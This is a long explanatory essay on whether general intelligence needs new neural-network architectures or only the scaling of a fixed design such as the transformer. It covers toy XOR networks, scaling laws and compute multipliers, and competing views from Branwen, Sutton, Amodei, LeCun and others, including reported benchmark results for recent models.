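# Whether General Intelligence Requires Architecture Search or Only the Scaling of a Fixed Network

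## What the question asks: structure, weights and scale

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through many simple, connected units. Nearly all the best-known AI systems of the 2020s, including chatbots that write text and code, are neural networks. What a network computes depends on its structure (which units it has and which units feed which others) and its weights (the numbers attached to the connections). People usually choose the structure first. Training then adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

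Researchers disagree about how much achieving general intelligence depends on a network's structure. Some think one adequate design is enough, as long as it keeps being made larger and trained on more data. Others think we still need a better design, which could come from human engineers, an automated search program, or a process like the evolution that produced brains. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what counts as structure and what counts as size, and a network of three units is enough to show both.

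### A network of three units

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a unit as a short calculation. The unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, sums the results, and adds a bias, which acts like a weight on an input that is always 1. It then passes the total through a simple non-linear function. One common choice, the rectifier, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An older kind of unit, the perceptron, outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise.

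A perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, computes the logical function AND if both weights are 1 and the bias is −1, because it then outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Changing the bias, which counts as a weight, to 0 makes the same unit compute OR without changing its structure.

However, no setting of the weights makes this unit compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the proof in 1969. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the bias is b, XOR requires w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be above zero, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be above zero. XOR also requires b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be zero or less, but their sum is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which can't be both above zero and zero or less.

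Adding one unit between the inputs and the output (a "hidden" unit) does not help if everything has to pass through it, because the output still depends on a single weighted sum. There are two quite different ways to fix this chain.

One is to add width by putting a second hidden unit beside the first. In the solution Jurafsky and Martin print, both hidden units are rectifiers that add the two inputs, and one has a bias of −1. The output is the unbiased unit's value minus twice the biased unit's value.

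| Inputs | Hidden unit, bias 0 | Hidden unit, bias −1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The other repair is to add connections. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) kept a single hidden unit and added a direct connection from each input to the output. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output, with a weight of −2, then cancels the two direct signals.

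Both networks compute the same function, but the added connections changed the topology, or what feeds what, while the added width made the network bigger without changing its plan. In this toy case, then, increasing the size can replace changing the topology. That isn't always possible. A lone perceptron has no hidden layer to widen, and a thousand perceptrons side by side, each reading the inputs and giving its own answer, would all fail at XOR. "Architecture" is a broader term that covers the operations, their sizes and the topology. A "fixed network" here means an architecture whose plan stays the same while its size, data and compute grow.

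The distinction between weights and structure is also not sharp. A connection with a weight of zero is equivalent to no connection. If a designer supplies more units and connections than the task needs, training can disable some of them, and in that sense it chooses a topology from those the architecture allows.

Training works by gradient descent. Rumelhart and colleagues' method runs an input forward through the network, compares the output with the target, and passes the error backward layer by layer to find how much each weight contributed. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For the XOR network with direct connections, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers proved in *Classification of all Stationary Points on a Neural Network Error Surface* that every minimum has zero error, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum with a higher error. Large networks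 have no such guarantee, though Rumelhart and colleagues already found in simulations that these minima seldom mattered.

### The transformer

Most large language models have the same basic architecture, the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. Text enters as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network represents each one as a list of numbers. It then alternates two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, each position draws information from other positions, and the network computes from the text how much to draw from each. A feedforward layer applies a small network to each position separately. This small network has one hidden layer, much like the widened XOR network, but far more units. The transformer adds each layer's output to that layer's input, so information can also bypass the layer, as it did through the direct connections above.

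The original model had two stacks, each with six blocks of these layers with the same structure, and represented each position with 512 numbers. Most later language models keep only one stack, in which a position can draw only on earlier positions, and learn by predicting the next token. The number of layers is set before training, and every token goes through all of them. (A looped network is a variant that runs the same block several times in one pass.) Attention makes the flow of information depend on the sentence, but the network's structure stays the same.

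Scaling up a transformer means adding layers, widening them, and training on more text. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) keep the ratio of width to depth at 128, so a model with 8 blocks has a width of 1,024 and deeper models are proportionally wider. They treat an architecture as a family of models, one for each compute budget, so a network can be "fixed" in this sense and still grow a thousandfold.

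### The scaling law and the compute multiplier

The usual measure of a language model's error is its loss. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. As training compute grows, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−g)

C is the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For a transformer, C is about six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Training a transformer with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens therefore takes roughly 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

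E is the floor, the loss that would remain no matter how much compute was used. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would often be unsure of the next word. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat the floor as a property of the data and put it at 1.9 for the web text they used. A loss of 1.9 means the model gives the right token a typical probability of about 15 percent.

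The coefficient A sets how far the curve lies above the floor, so halving A halves that distance at every amount of compute. The exponent g sets how quickly the distance shrinks as compute grows, and it is usually small. With the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for a small modern transformer, ten times the compute removes only about 19 percent of the distance, and removing half of it takes about 1,700 times the compute. On a plot of the distance against compute, with both axes logarithmic, the law is a straight line whose height is set by A and whose slope is set by g.

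Differences in loss are hard to judge by eye, so researchers convert them into compute. The compute multiplier is how many times as much compute one architecture needs as another to reach the same loss. If a variant has a multiplier of 1.25 over the standard transformer, the transformer needs 1.25 times as much compute as the variant. Gundlach and colleagues call this "compute-equivalent gain".

If two architectures have the same floor and exponent and differ only in their coefficients, A₁ and A₂, the multiplier is (A₁/A₂)^(1/g) at every scale. Because g is small, 1/g is large, so a slight difference in loss corresponds to a noticeable difference in compute. At g = 0.093, lowering the coefficient by 2 percent has the same effect as using about 1.24 times the compute. When the exponents differ, the multiplier changes with scale, and the architecture with the larger exponent gains more from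 each increase in compute.

### General capability

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but the dispute is about general capability, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Loss and capability are correlated to some extent. Chen and colleagues used small training runs to forecast that a model with 7.4 billion weights would score 0.384 on CORE, a set of language-model tests, and it scored 0.387. But such tests cover only part of what people mean by general intelligence.

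The two sides also mean different things by "general intelligence." According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey two decades ago had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a model in 2023, the two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

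*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts human psychological tests to ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, but both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. A network could score 90 percent with one area missing altogether, so a rising total does not rule out a structural limit in one area.

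*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects definitions based on comparison with humans, on the grounds that people vary enormously and that human skill is itself adapted to a narrow range of tasks. Others prefer degrees of generality to a single threshold. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel with five levels of generality, the highest covering all human cognitive tasks.

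Some definitions of intelligence do much to settle the architecture question in advance. In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticizes this definition. It makes a network that needs vastly more practice than a rival to master every task less intelligent, however well it eventually performs. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) identifies another family of definitions that require a unifying mechanism, which makes structure part of the term's meaning. The working definition here is competence across tasks, so how much practice a system needs and what mechanism it uses remain empirical questions.

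### Necessity, efficiency and origin

Even with the terms settled, "does general intelligence require finding the right architecture?" can be read in three ways.

The claim may be one of necessity, meaning that a fixed network cannot reach general intelligence at any size, just as a single perceptron cannot compute XOR. In a scaling experiment, the fixed network's loss would level off above the loss that a better architecture reaches. The compute multiplier at that lower loss would be undefined or, as Gundlach and colleagues informally put it, infinite.

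Or it may be a claim about efficiency, that the fixed network can reach general intelligence but needs far more resources to do so. The multiplier on those resources is then large but finite.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which transformers displaced, have no attention. They read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers, none with more than 29 million weights, on the same web text. At a loss 3.4 above the floor (the estimated limit that loss approaches with scale), the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute. At 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. Separate fits for the LSTM and the transformers all put the floor close to 1.9, so the LSTM's floor did not appear to be higher. Attention was therefore not necessary for reaching these losses, but it greatly reduced the compute required.

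That evidence comes from small models and short texts. The training sequences were only 128 tokens long, and an LSTM might well do worse on a task that depends on something thousands of tokens back. The gap also grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the amount of compute used for training in 2023, about 100,000 times more than in their own runs, and estimated that an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as an early-style transformer. A training run costing $100 million would then cost about $35 billion. In practice, a large enough difference in efficiency is hard to distinguish from a need for the more efficient architecture.

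The remaining reading concerns who or what supplies the structure. People designed both the LSTM and the transformer. Rumelhart and colleagues also designed their XOR network by hand, but Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, used an evolutionary program that began with no hidden units and added units and connections by mutation. The program found a working XOR network in all 100 runs, and in 22 of them the network had one hidden unit, the fewest possible. Training can also supply structure, by effectively removing connections when the design includes more than the network needs.

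The answer on origin does not follow from the answers on necessity and efficiency. Someone can believe that the right architecture is necessary and still see no need for further search, because they think people found an adequate one in 2017.

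## The case that scaling one architecture is enough

The scaling hypothesis is the view that researchers already have an adequate architecture, and that making it larger will produce general intelligence. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues, roughly, that simple, uniform networks keep improving with more compute and data, and that if the data are hard and varied enough, they can only keep improving by learning general skills. It also argues that general methods have overtaken hand-built structure before, in several fields of AI. On this view, once an architecture is good enough to scale, the rest of its structure matters little.

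### Simple networks that keep improving

Branwen was responding to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and an architecture that dated from early 2018. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token of internet text. Although nobody had designed the network to do this, it could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

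Branwen had suspected that the returns to size were already tailing off. Instead, GPT-3 stayed on the curve that smaller models had traced:

L(C) = 2.57·C^(−0.048)

One unit of C here is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is what a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second completes in a day. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these units, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much compute would lower the loss to 1.24, raising the typical probability of the right token from about 18 percent to 29 percent. The formula lets the loss fall toward zero, so it can't hold forever. It also doesn't predict which abilities come with a lower loss, and Branwen admitted to not knowing this or knowing anyone who did.

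What Branwen calls the strong form of the hypothesis applies only "once we find a scalable architecture," such as attention or convolution (a layer that looks for the same small patterns all over an image). More sophisticated behavior should then emerge from size alone, because such behavior is the easiest way to do well on all the data. In the weak form, which Branwen attributes to the AI lab DeepMind, researchers still have to find several algorithms, roughly one for each module of a mammal's brain, and each can then scale. Both forms call for very large computers, but the weak form leaves more structure to find.

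### Why prediction might require general skills

Falling loss would not mean much if networks achieved it by memorizing more text. Branwen argues that memorizing eventually becomes less efficient than learning a general method. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general method for addition would take up, so early in training it does better by memorizing answers. But the internet contains far more sums than any table can hold, so calculating the answer eventually becomes the most efficient way to predict the next one.

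The same should hold for language. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits to encode each one. Learning how common each letter is lowers that to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to between 3 and 4. Sentences start to make sense at around 2, and people need about 0.7. The remaining gains are small on average but require much more understanding. For example, choosing correctly between "he" and "she" in a sentence about Janelle improves the average by less than 0.02 bits per character. On this argument, a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to know what a freezer does to ice cream and keep track of who is alive and what each person in a story is planning.

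There is some evidence that variety in the data has this effect. Branwen cites experiments with video games in which agents trained on a few hundred levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others. Agents trained on thousands of levels began to cope with levels they had never seen. Branwen also quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, whose team found that systems with memory learned how to learn whenever they trained on a series of related tasks, whichever architecture the team used.

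However, the argument from prediction only shows that near-perfect prediction would require understanding, not that training will achieve it. Branwen raises this problem too, and compares the argument to theoretical algorithms that solve every problem given a computer larger than the universe. The world might not contain enough text, or the network's performance might level off because abstraction needs "an entirely different architecture." Branwen took GPT-3 as a sign that neither was happening, so this step of the case is an empirical bet rather than a deduction.

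### The Bitter Lesson

The historical part of the case comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton argues that AI researchers who relied on computation have repeatedly outperformed those who built their own knowledge into programs.

The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more calculation. Neural networks later used even more calculation and less built-in knowledge. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges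 and standard shapes, but now use neural networks instead. Sutton says that in each case the built-in knowledge helped in the short run and then held progress back.

This history supports the scaling hypothesis only indirectly. The losing programs contained human knowledge about a subject, such as chess strategy or the sounds of speech. A transformer contains very little of that, so Sutton's examples don't show whether some other general-purpose architecture would beat it. Sutton also says the winning vision systems kept some built-in structure, namely convolution and "certain kinds of invariances." The history does show that systems with a little general structure and a lot of computation have beaten systems built with much more specialized structure.

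Sutton also says that learning and search keep improving with more computation. By search he mostly means looking through possible moves in a game. But he ends by saying that our methods should discover how to capture the world's complexity, instead of us doing it ourselves. People designed the transformer by hand, so a reader could take this advice as a reason to let programs look for a better architecture.

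### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a broader version of the claim, which he calls the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis." He dates it to 2017 and restated it in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He says clever new methods matter little compared with seven things: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two conditions that keep the numbers inside the network stable.

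The last two items on this list involve architecture, though neither names it. The normalization layers that keep a transformer's values within a workable range are part of its design. For Amodei, then, the main purpose of architecture is to let training run smoothly.

Amodei also extends the argument from text prediction to reinforcement learning. Several companies have reported that scores on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and he says Anthropic sees the same on a wide variety of tasks. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as Patel pointed out, no scaling law for reinforcement learning is publicly known. Amodei expects broad training to matter here as it did with text. He recalls that GPT-1, which learned mostly from fiction, generalized poorly, while GPT-2, which learned from a wide sample of the web, could continue a pattern of house sizes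 and prices it had never seen.

Amodei describes his hypothesis as basically the same as Sutton's, but Sutton does not think scaling language models is the way forward. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, paraphrased him as objecting that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data, or specially built practice environments, to learn to use Excel. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they want to build agents that keep learning from their own experience rather than from people.

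Amodei finds it puzzling that models train on trillions of tokens when no human sees trillions of words, but he guesses that it doesn't matter. A language model starts from random weights, whereas a human brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore places training somewhere between human learning and human evolution, and points out that a trained model can learn quickly from a long prompt. He thus defends the claim that scaling is sufficient without claiming that it is efficient. His argument relies on the assumption that training on more data can make up for the lack of the evolved structure that helps humans learn.

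Amodei sees a 90 percent chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Most of his remaining technical doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

### What the strongest models can do

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the best evidence so far that the improvement has continued. It scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls that test saturated.

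Its results on ARC-AGI-3 are more relevant to general capability. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. Among earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent, according to Raschka (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

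ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model can use and remember. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the other, which also kept the model's internal reasoning state between requests and condensed long conversations, Astra scored at least 96.7 percent at every effort setting and 99.9 percent at best.

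The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the 37-point gap as a reason to discount the higher figure. The weights were the same in both cases, so the gap did come from outside the network. But the harness cannot account for the whole advance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and three times Sol's 7.8 percent would still be far below Astra's score with the standard harness.

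Astra's play also bears on Sutton's objection. With its reasoning state kept, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need much more exploration than people do. At least within a single game, a model with fixed weights can now learn from less experience than a typical human player, although it still needed an enormous amount of data beforehand.

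Some people took these results as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived," and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) replied that neither had defined AGI or given a test for it, and that no generally accepted test exists. It also listed weaker results, including 41.4 percent on AutomationBench and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the ARC Prize games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

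Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure scaling, has argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the system impressive but expected it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. He felt vindicated because Astra had tracked the games in a compact symbolic notation. But ARC Prize found that notation in the notes Astra wrote for itself as it played. A network can write symbols, as a chatbot does when it writes algebra, without special machinery for them in its architecture.

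Later results have made the test less useful for settling the question. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent when its reasoning state was kept, and that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, using an open-source program that runs offline. Much smaller recursive models had also done well on earlier ARC tests. The conditions differed too much to compare these results directly, but a high score on these puzzles is weak evidence that size in particular produced it.

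### What is public about their architecture

Astra's scores support the case for scaling a fixed network only if they came from one. OpenAI attributes the model to bets on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment." That list doesn't include a change of architecture, but it doesn't rule one out.

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used "recurrent depth," which would make it a looped network. *Astra* (Reece, 2026) summarizes that report and quotes a response from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, mainly about whether people could still monitor the model's written reasoning. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese explainer from 华尔街见闻, also reports Pachocki as saying that the depth of the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

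Depth here means the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. If Pachocki is right, the large gains since GPT-4 came without this chain getting much longer, whether or not Astra repeats some of its layers. That is consistent with a fairly stable basic design, but the kinds of layer, the connections between them and the number of weights active at once could still have changed.

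Without those details, or the amount of compute and data each model used, outsiders cannot tell how much of Astra's improvement came from scale, training methods or structure. The record shows that progress with large neural networks had not stopped by late 2026, but not that the 2017 transformer would have done as well with the same resources.

### Whether the architecture has stayed fixed

Critics of the scaling hypothesis can object that the network has changed as it has grown. The published designs of open models support this.

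One common change, the mixture of experts, replaces the single small network in a feedforward layer with many, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks four, the layer stores the weights of all 64 but does only about four experts' worth of arithmetic per token. The full set of connections stays the same, but the part in use varies from token to token. Amodei mentions in passing that these models have changed how companies manage memory.

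Other changes affect attention. In the original form, now called full attention, each position can draw on every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, describe hybrids, which mix full attention with cheaper layers, as a mainstream choice for language models. They use two as their baselines:

| Model | Cheaper layers | Full attention |
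|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Three Gated DeltaNet layers | One layer |
| OLMo3 | Three sliding-window layers | One layer |

Both models repeat their pattern through the network. In a sliding-window layer, each position attends only to a fixed number of recent positions. With a window of 1,000 tokens, the 100,000th token attends to 1,000 positions instead of 100,000. For that token, three sliding-window layers and one full layer cover 103,000 positions, while four full layers cover 400,000, so the mixed design does about a quarter of the work.

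Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention. Each layer keeps a fixed-size memory instead of attending to earlier positions. At every token, the layer partly erases what was stored under a similar key, then writes the new content. A gate controls how quickly older content fades. Because the memory has a fixed size, the computation per token stays the same however long the text becomes, but everything the layer retains has to fit in that memory.

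Supporters of scaling can reply that changes like these mostly save money. Branwen argued this about the transformer itself, writing that older recurrent networks "probably would've worked" too, at much greater expense. LSTM experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support this, because the extra compute LSTMs needed grew with scale but their loss did not level off at a higher value.

The reply is strongest for sliding windows. A full-attention layer can learn to put almost no weight on distant positions, so a window adds nothing that full attention couldn't do. A feedforward layer wide enough to contain every expert could in principle approximate what the experts and their router do, though it would use more computation per token. Gated DeltaNet is a harder case, because rewriting a memory at each token is a different operation from attending to stored text. It is usually used to make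 models more efficient, but that doesn't guarantee that a standard transformer of the same depth could do everything it does.

Companies' behavior doesn't settle the point either. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. A company might do that because it expects the transformer to hit a limit, or because training runs are so expensive that even a small saving is worth a lot.

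The most useful evidence may be the designs that failed. If most reasonable alternatives worked about equally well at scale, the choice of architecture would seem to matter little, but it would matter much more if only a few worked. As Wang and colleagues complain, though, the teams behind models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi rarely publish which ideas they abandoned or why.

Supporters could also label every successful change a detail after the fact, which would make the hypothesis impossible to refute. To avoid that, they need to say what would count against it. A new architecture would count against it if it had a lower floor, or an ability that the old design lacked at every size. Researchers can look for both by measuring the gains from post-2017 changes in small models and extrapolating to larger ones. The direct test would be to train the 2017 design on a 2026 budget, but a company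 that already has a cheaper design has little reason to pay for that.

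## The case that people must design a new architecture

Many well-known AI researchers doubt that larger language models will reach general intelligence, and several have left big companies to build something else. Some of their complaints are about the training objective, meaning the error that training tries to reduce. Others are about the training procedure, which includes what data the network learns from and when its weights change. Engineers could change either one without changing the transformer. Many of the complaints therefore don't call for a new architecture, although people often describe these researchers as wanting one.

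A few critics doubt neural networks in general. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2025) argues that deep neural networks, which underlie nearly all current AI methods, are poor candidates for general intelligence. Most other critics would keep neural networks but change how they work or learn.

### Weights that stop changing

Companies normally freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so the model can use whatever is in its prompt but doesn't keep learning from experience as animals do. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Zuzanna Stamirowska, chief executive of the startup Pathway, says that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience." Pathway began work on an alternative, called Dragon Hatchling, because its founders thought that longer prompts and document lookup were poor substitutes for memory. One version of Dragon Hatchling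 has 150 million weights.

Developers choose to freeze a transformer's weights, since nothing in the architecture prevents further gradient descent after release. But learning something new can overwrite something old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Even a perceptron can forget in this way. Suppose it has a third input, which is 0 when the task is AND and 1 when the task is OR. Weights of 1 on all three inputs and a bias of −1 handle both tasks, so the same structure can represent both.

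Suppose the perceptron first learns AND, with weights of 1, 1 and 0 and a bias of −1, and then trains only on OR. The standard rule adds the inputs to the weights and 1 to the bias when the output is too low, and subtracts them when it is too high. Training ends with weights of 2, 2 and 0 and a bias of −1. The perceptron then computes OR correctly but outputs 1 for "0 AND 1." Mixing the AND examples with the OR examples would have prevented this.

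Forgetting therefore doesn't prove that an architecture is inadequate. But a large model has a great deal of old material to rehearse, and a network that stored new memories separately might learn with far less computation. That would make a different architecture more efficient, but not necessary unless someone shows that no training procedure could prevent forgetting in the existing one.

### The amount and kind of data

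Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on convolutional networks, makes the best-known version of the argument from data. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). In a September 2026 conference speech, he pointed out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours (Leiphone, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, edited Chinese version). Companies have billions of hours of driving recordings, yet no car can drive itself everywhere.

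LeCun also compares a language model's training data with what a child sees. All public text on the internet comes to about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, and would take one person 400,000 years to read. A child's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibers, each carrying about one byte per second. Leiphone's text gives the figure for a four-year-old as 60,000 waking hours, which must be a mistake, because four years contain only about 35,000 hours. At 11 waking hours a day, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which is still roughly as much data as all that text.

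The young driver seems to learn from very little, but the four-year-old has already received as many bytes as the language model. Much of that visual data is repetitive, so the number of bytes doesn't measure how much a child could learn from it. Still, if the driver's advantage comes from years of watching the world, the remedy may be video and other sensory data rather than a new architecture. Architecture matters more if the advantage comes from the way the brain is built.

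LeCun's definition of intelligence also affects his conclusion. Like Chollet, he measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks, but he also counts the range of tasks it can learn quickly. By that standard, a system that needs vast amounts of practice lacks intelligence as well as efficiency.

### Predicting tokens and pixels

LeCun's main proposal is that AI systems should have a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A system with a good world model can compare the predicted results of several actions before choosing one. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said almost no current systems that act in the world can predict what their actions will do.

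He thinks predicting raw data is a bad way to learn such a model. If a camera films the corner of a room, the next frame may depend on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't contain that information. A network trained to predict every pixel uses capacity on details that nobody could predict.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. As *World Models* (2026) explains, a JEPA predicts a representation of the next observation, meaning a list of numbers that summarizes it, and never has to reconstruct the observation itself. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small one, with LeCun as a co-author. An encoder turns each video frame into a representation z. A predictor then takes the current representation and an action and estimates the next one, ẑ. Training reduces

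‖ẑ − z‖² + λR

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations. With this term alone, the encoder could give every frame the same useless representation, and the predictor would always be right. The second term, R, prevents this "collapse" by pushing the representations to spread out in a bell curve along every direction, and λ, usually 0.1, sets the weight of R.

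To plan, the system encodes the present scene and a picture of the goal. It tries out sequences of actions in the predictor, keeps those that end nearest the goal, and refines them. It then carries out the first few actions and plans again. With only 15 million weights, it had an 18 percent higher success rate than an earlier JEPA at pushing a block into place. It also planned up to 48 times as fast as a system built on a large pre-trained vision model. But it did worse than both rivals in the simplest environment, and it can plan only a short way ahead.

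This experiment mostly changed the training objective, despite the word "architecture" in JEPA's name. The encoder and predictor are both transformers, and a convolutional encoder worked about as well. LeCun's full plan does involve more structure. His 2022 position paper, whose abstract Benzon posted in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes "an architecture and training paradigms," including a configurable world model and intrinsic motivation.

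It is also unclear whether predicting tokens prevents a network from learning a world model. Transformer describes two experiments with conflicting results. In one, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In the other, transformers predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map was full of nonsensical routes.

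*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses a mathematical argument to conclude that good token prediction doesn't guarantee good predictions when a model runs forward on its internal states alone. A language model's last step turns its internal state into token probabilities, and different states can produce the same probabilities, so some errors in the state don't affect the loss. The paper also finds that a single compact summary of the past can be enough for both kinds of prediction. A network trained on tokens could therefore have the right internal model, but its loss wouldn't prove that it did.

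### Reasoning in a fixed stack of layers

The complaint about reasoning concerns architecture more directly. LeCun says a language model doesn't reason while producing a single token, because the input passes through the layers only once. Writing out a chain of thought compensates for this by letting each new token build on earlier ones. Stamirowska regards this as an add-on to the transformer and thinks reasoning shouldn't have to be in words. Pathway wants its models to reason in their internal states instead.

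Whether a fixed number of layers limits what a model can work out is partly a mathematical question. In practice, though, a fixed network can be run repeatedly, so iteration doesn't have to be built into its structure. In the planner of Maes and colleagues, a search program repeatedly calls the same six-layer predictor. A language model writing a chain of thought also reuses one fixed stack of layers, storing intermediate results in its own text.

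Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, thinks language models need to be combined with a symbolic procedure, meaning a program that manipulates explicit concepts and relations. He compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data and more weights but always has small holes. In his view, people invent new concepts by revising a graph of the concepts they already have, which a model with fixed weights and a fixed architecture can't do.

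Cao's evidence so far is thin. His company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modeled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got similar designs that looked passable to them, although they aren't engineers. Scientists had also been publishing papers on such structures for decades. An invention that nobody could trace to the training data would be better evidence, but that is hard to show.

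### Researchers who expect a missing idea

Other doubters are less specific about what is missing. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose chief technology officer, Llion Jones, co-invented the transformer, announced its Frontier Intelligence Group in September 2026. Sakana AI (2026) says current systems invent facts, handle real novelty poorly and use too much energy, while animals learn continuously from far less data. The company says it would be surprised if no major breakthroughs remained to be made.

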